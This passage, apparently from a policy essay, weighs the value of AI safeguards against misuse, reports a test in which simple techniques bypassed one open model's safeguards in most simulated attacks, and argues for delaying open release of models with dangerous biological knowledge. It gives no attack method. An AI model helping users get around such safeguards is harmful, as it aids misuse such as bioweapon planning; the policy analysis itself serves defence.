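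Safeguards on commercial services should also keep some of their value, as X's limits on Grok did. In biology, novices need an AI's help most and are also the most likely to use a convenient commercial service, so these safeguards could stop some of them. The share stopped would probably be smaller than with Grok, because someone planning mass murder has more reason to look for an alternative than someone who wants to mock a classmate. Websites that run open models for their visitors make alternatives easier to find.

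Safeguards that users can easily get around offer much less protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks but failed against Anthropic's own models. The test came from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so an outside group should repeat it. The result matters mainly for people who use the model through a website rather than running their own copy.

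Governments accept a level of failure with deepfakes that would be reckless with biological weapons. Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on AI capabilities are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted. Most election fakes don't seem to meet the condition on harm. Nudification tools meet all three conditions, and a model that gives novices expert help with pathogens probably does too. A general model that is good at programming, and therefore at hacking, clearly meets the condition on harm, but restricting it would also keep the best tools from many defenders. The case for delaying an open release is therefore stronger for dangerous biological knowledge than for hacking skills, especially if developers can remove that knowledge without damaging the rest of the model.

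Biology also allows a kind of prevention that was never available against deepfakes. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious one before anyone is hurt, even if the customer used a model whose weights are public.
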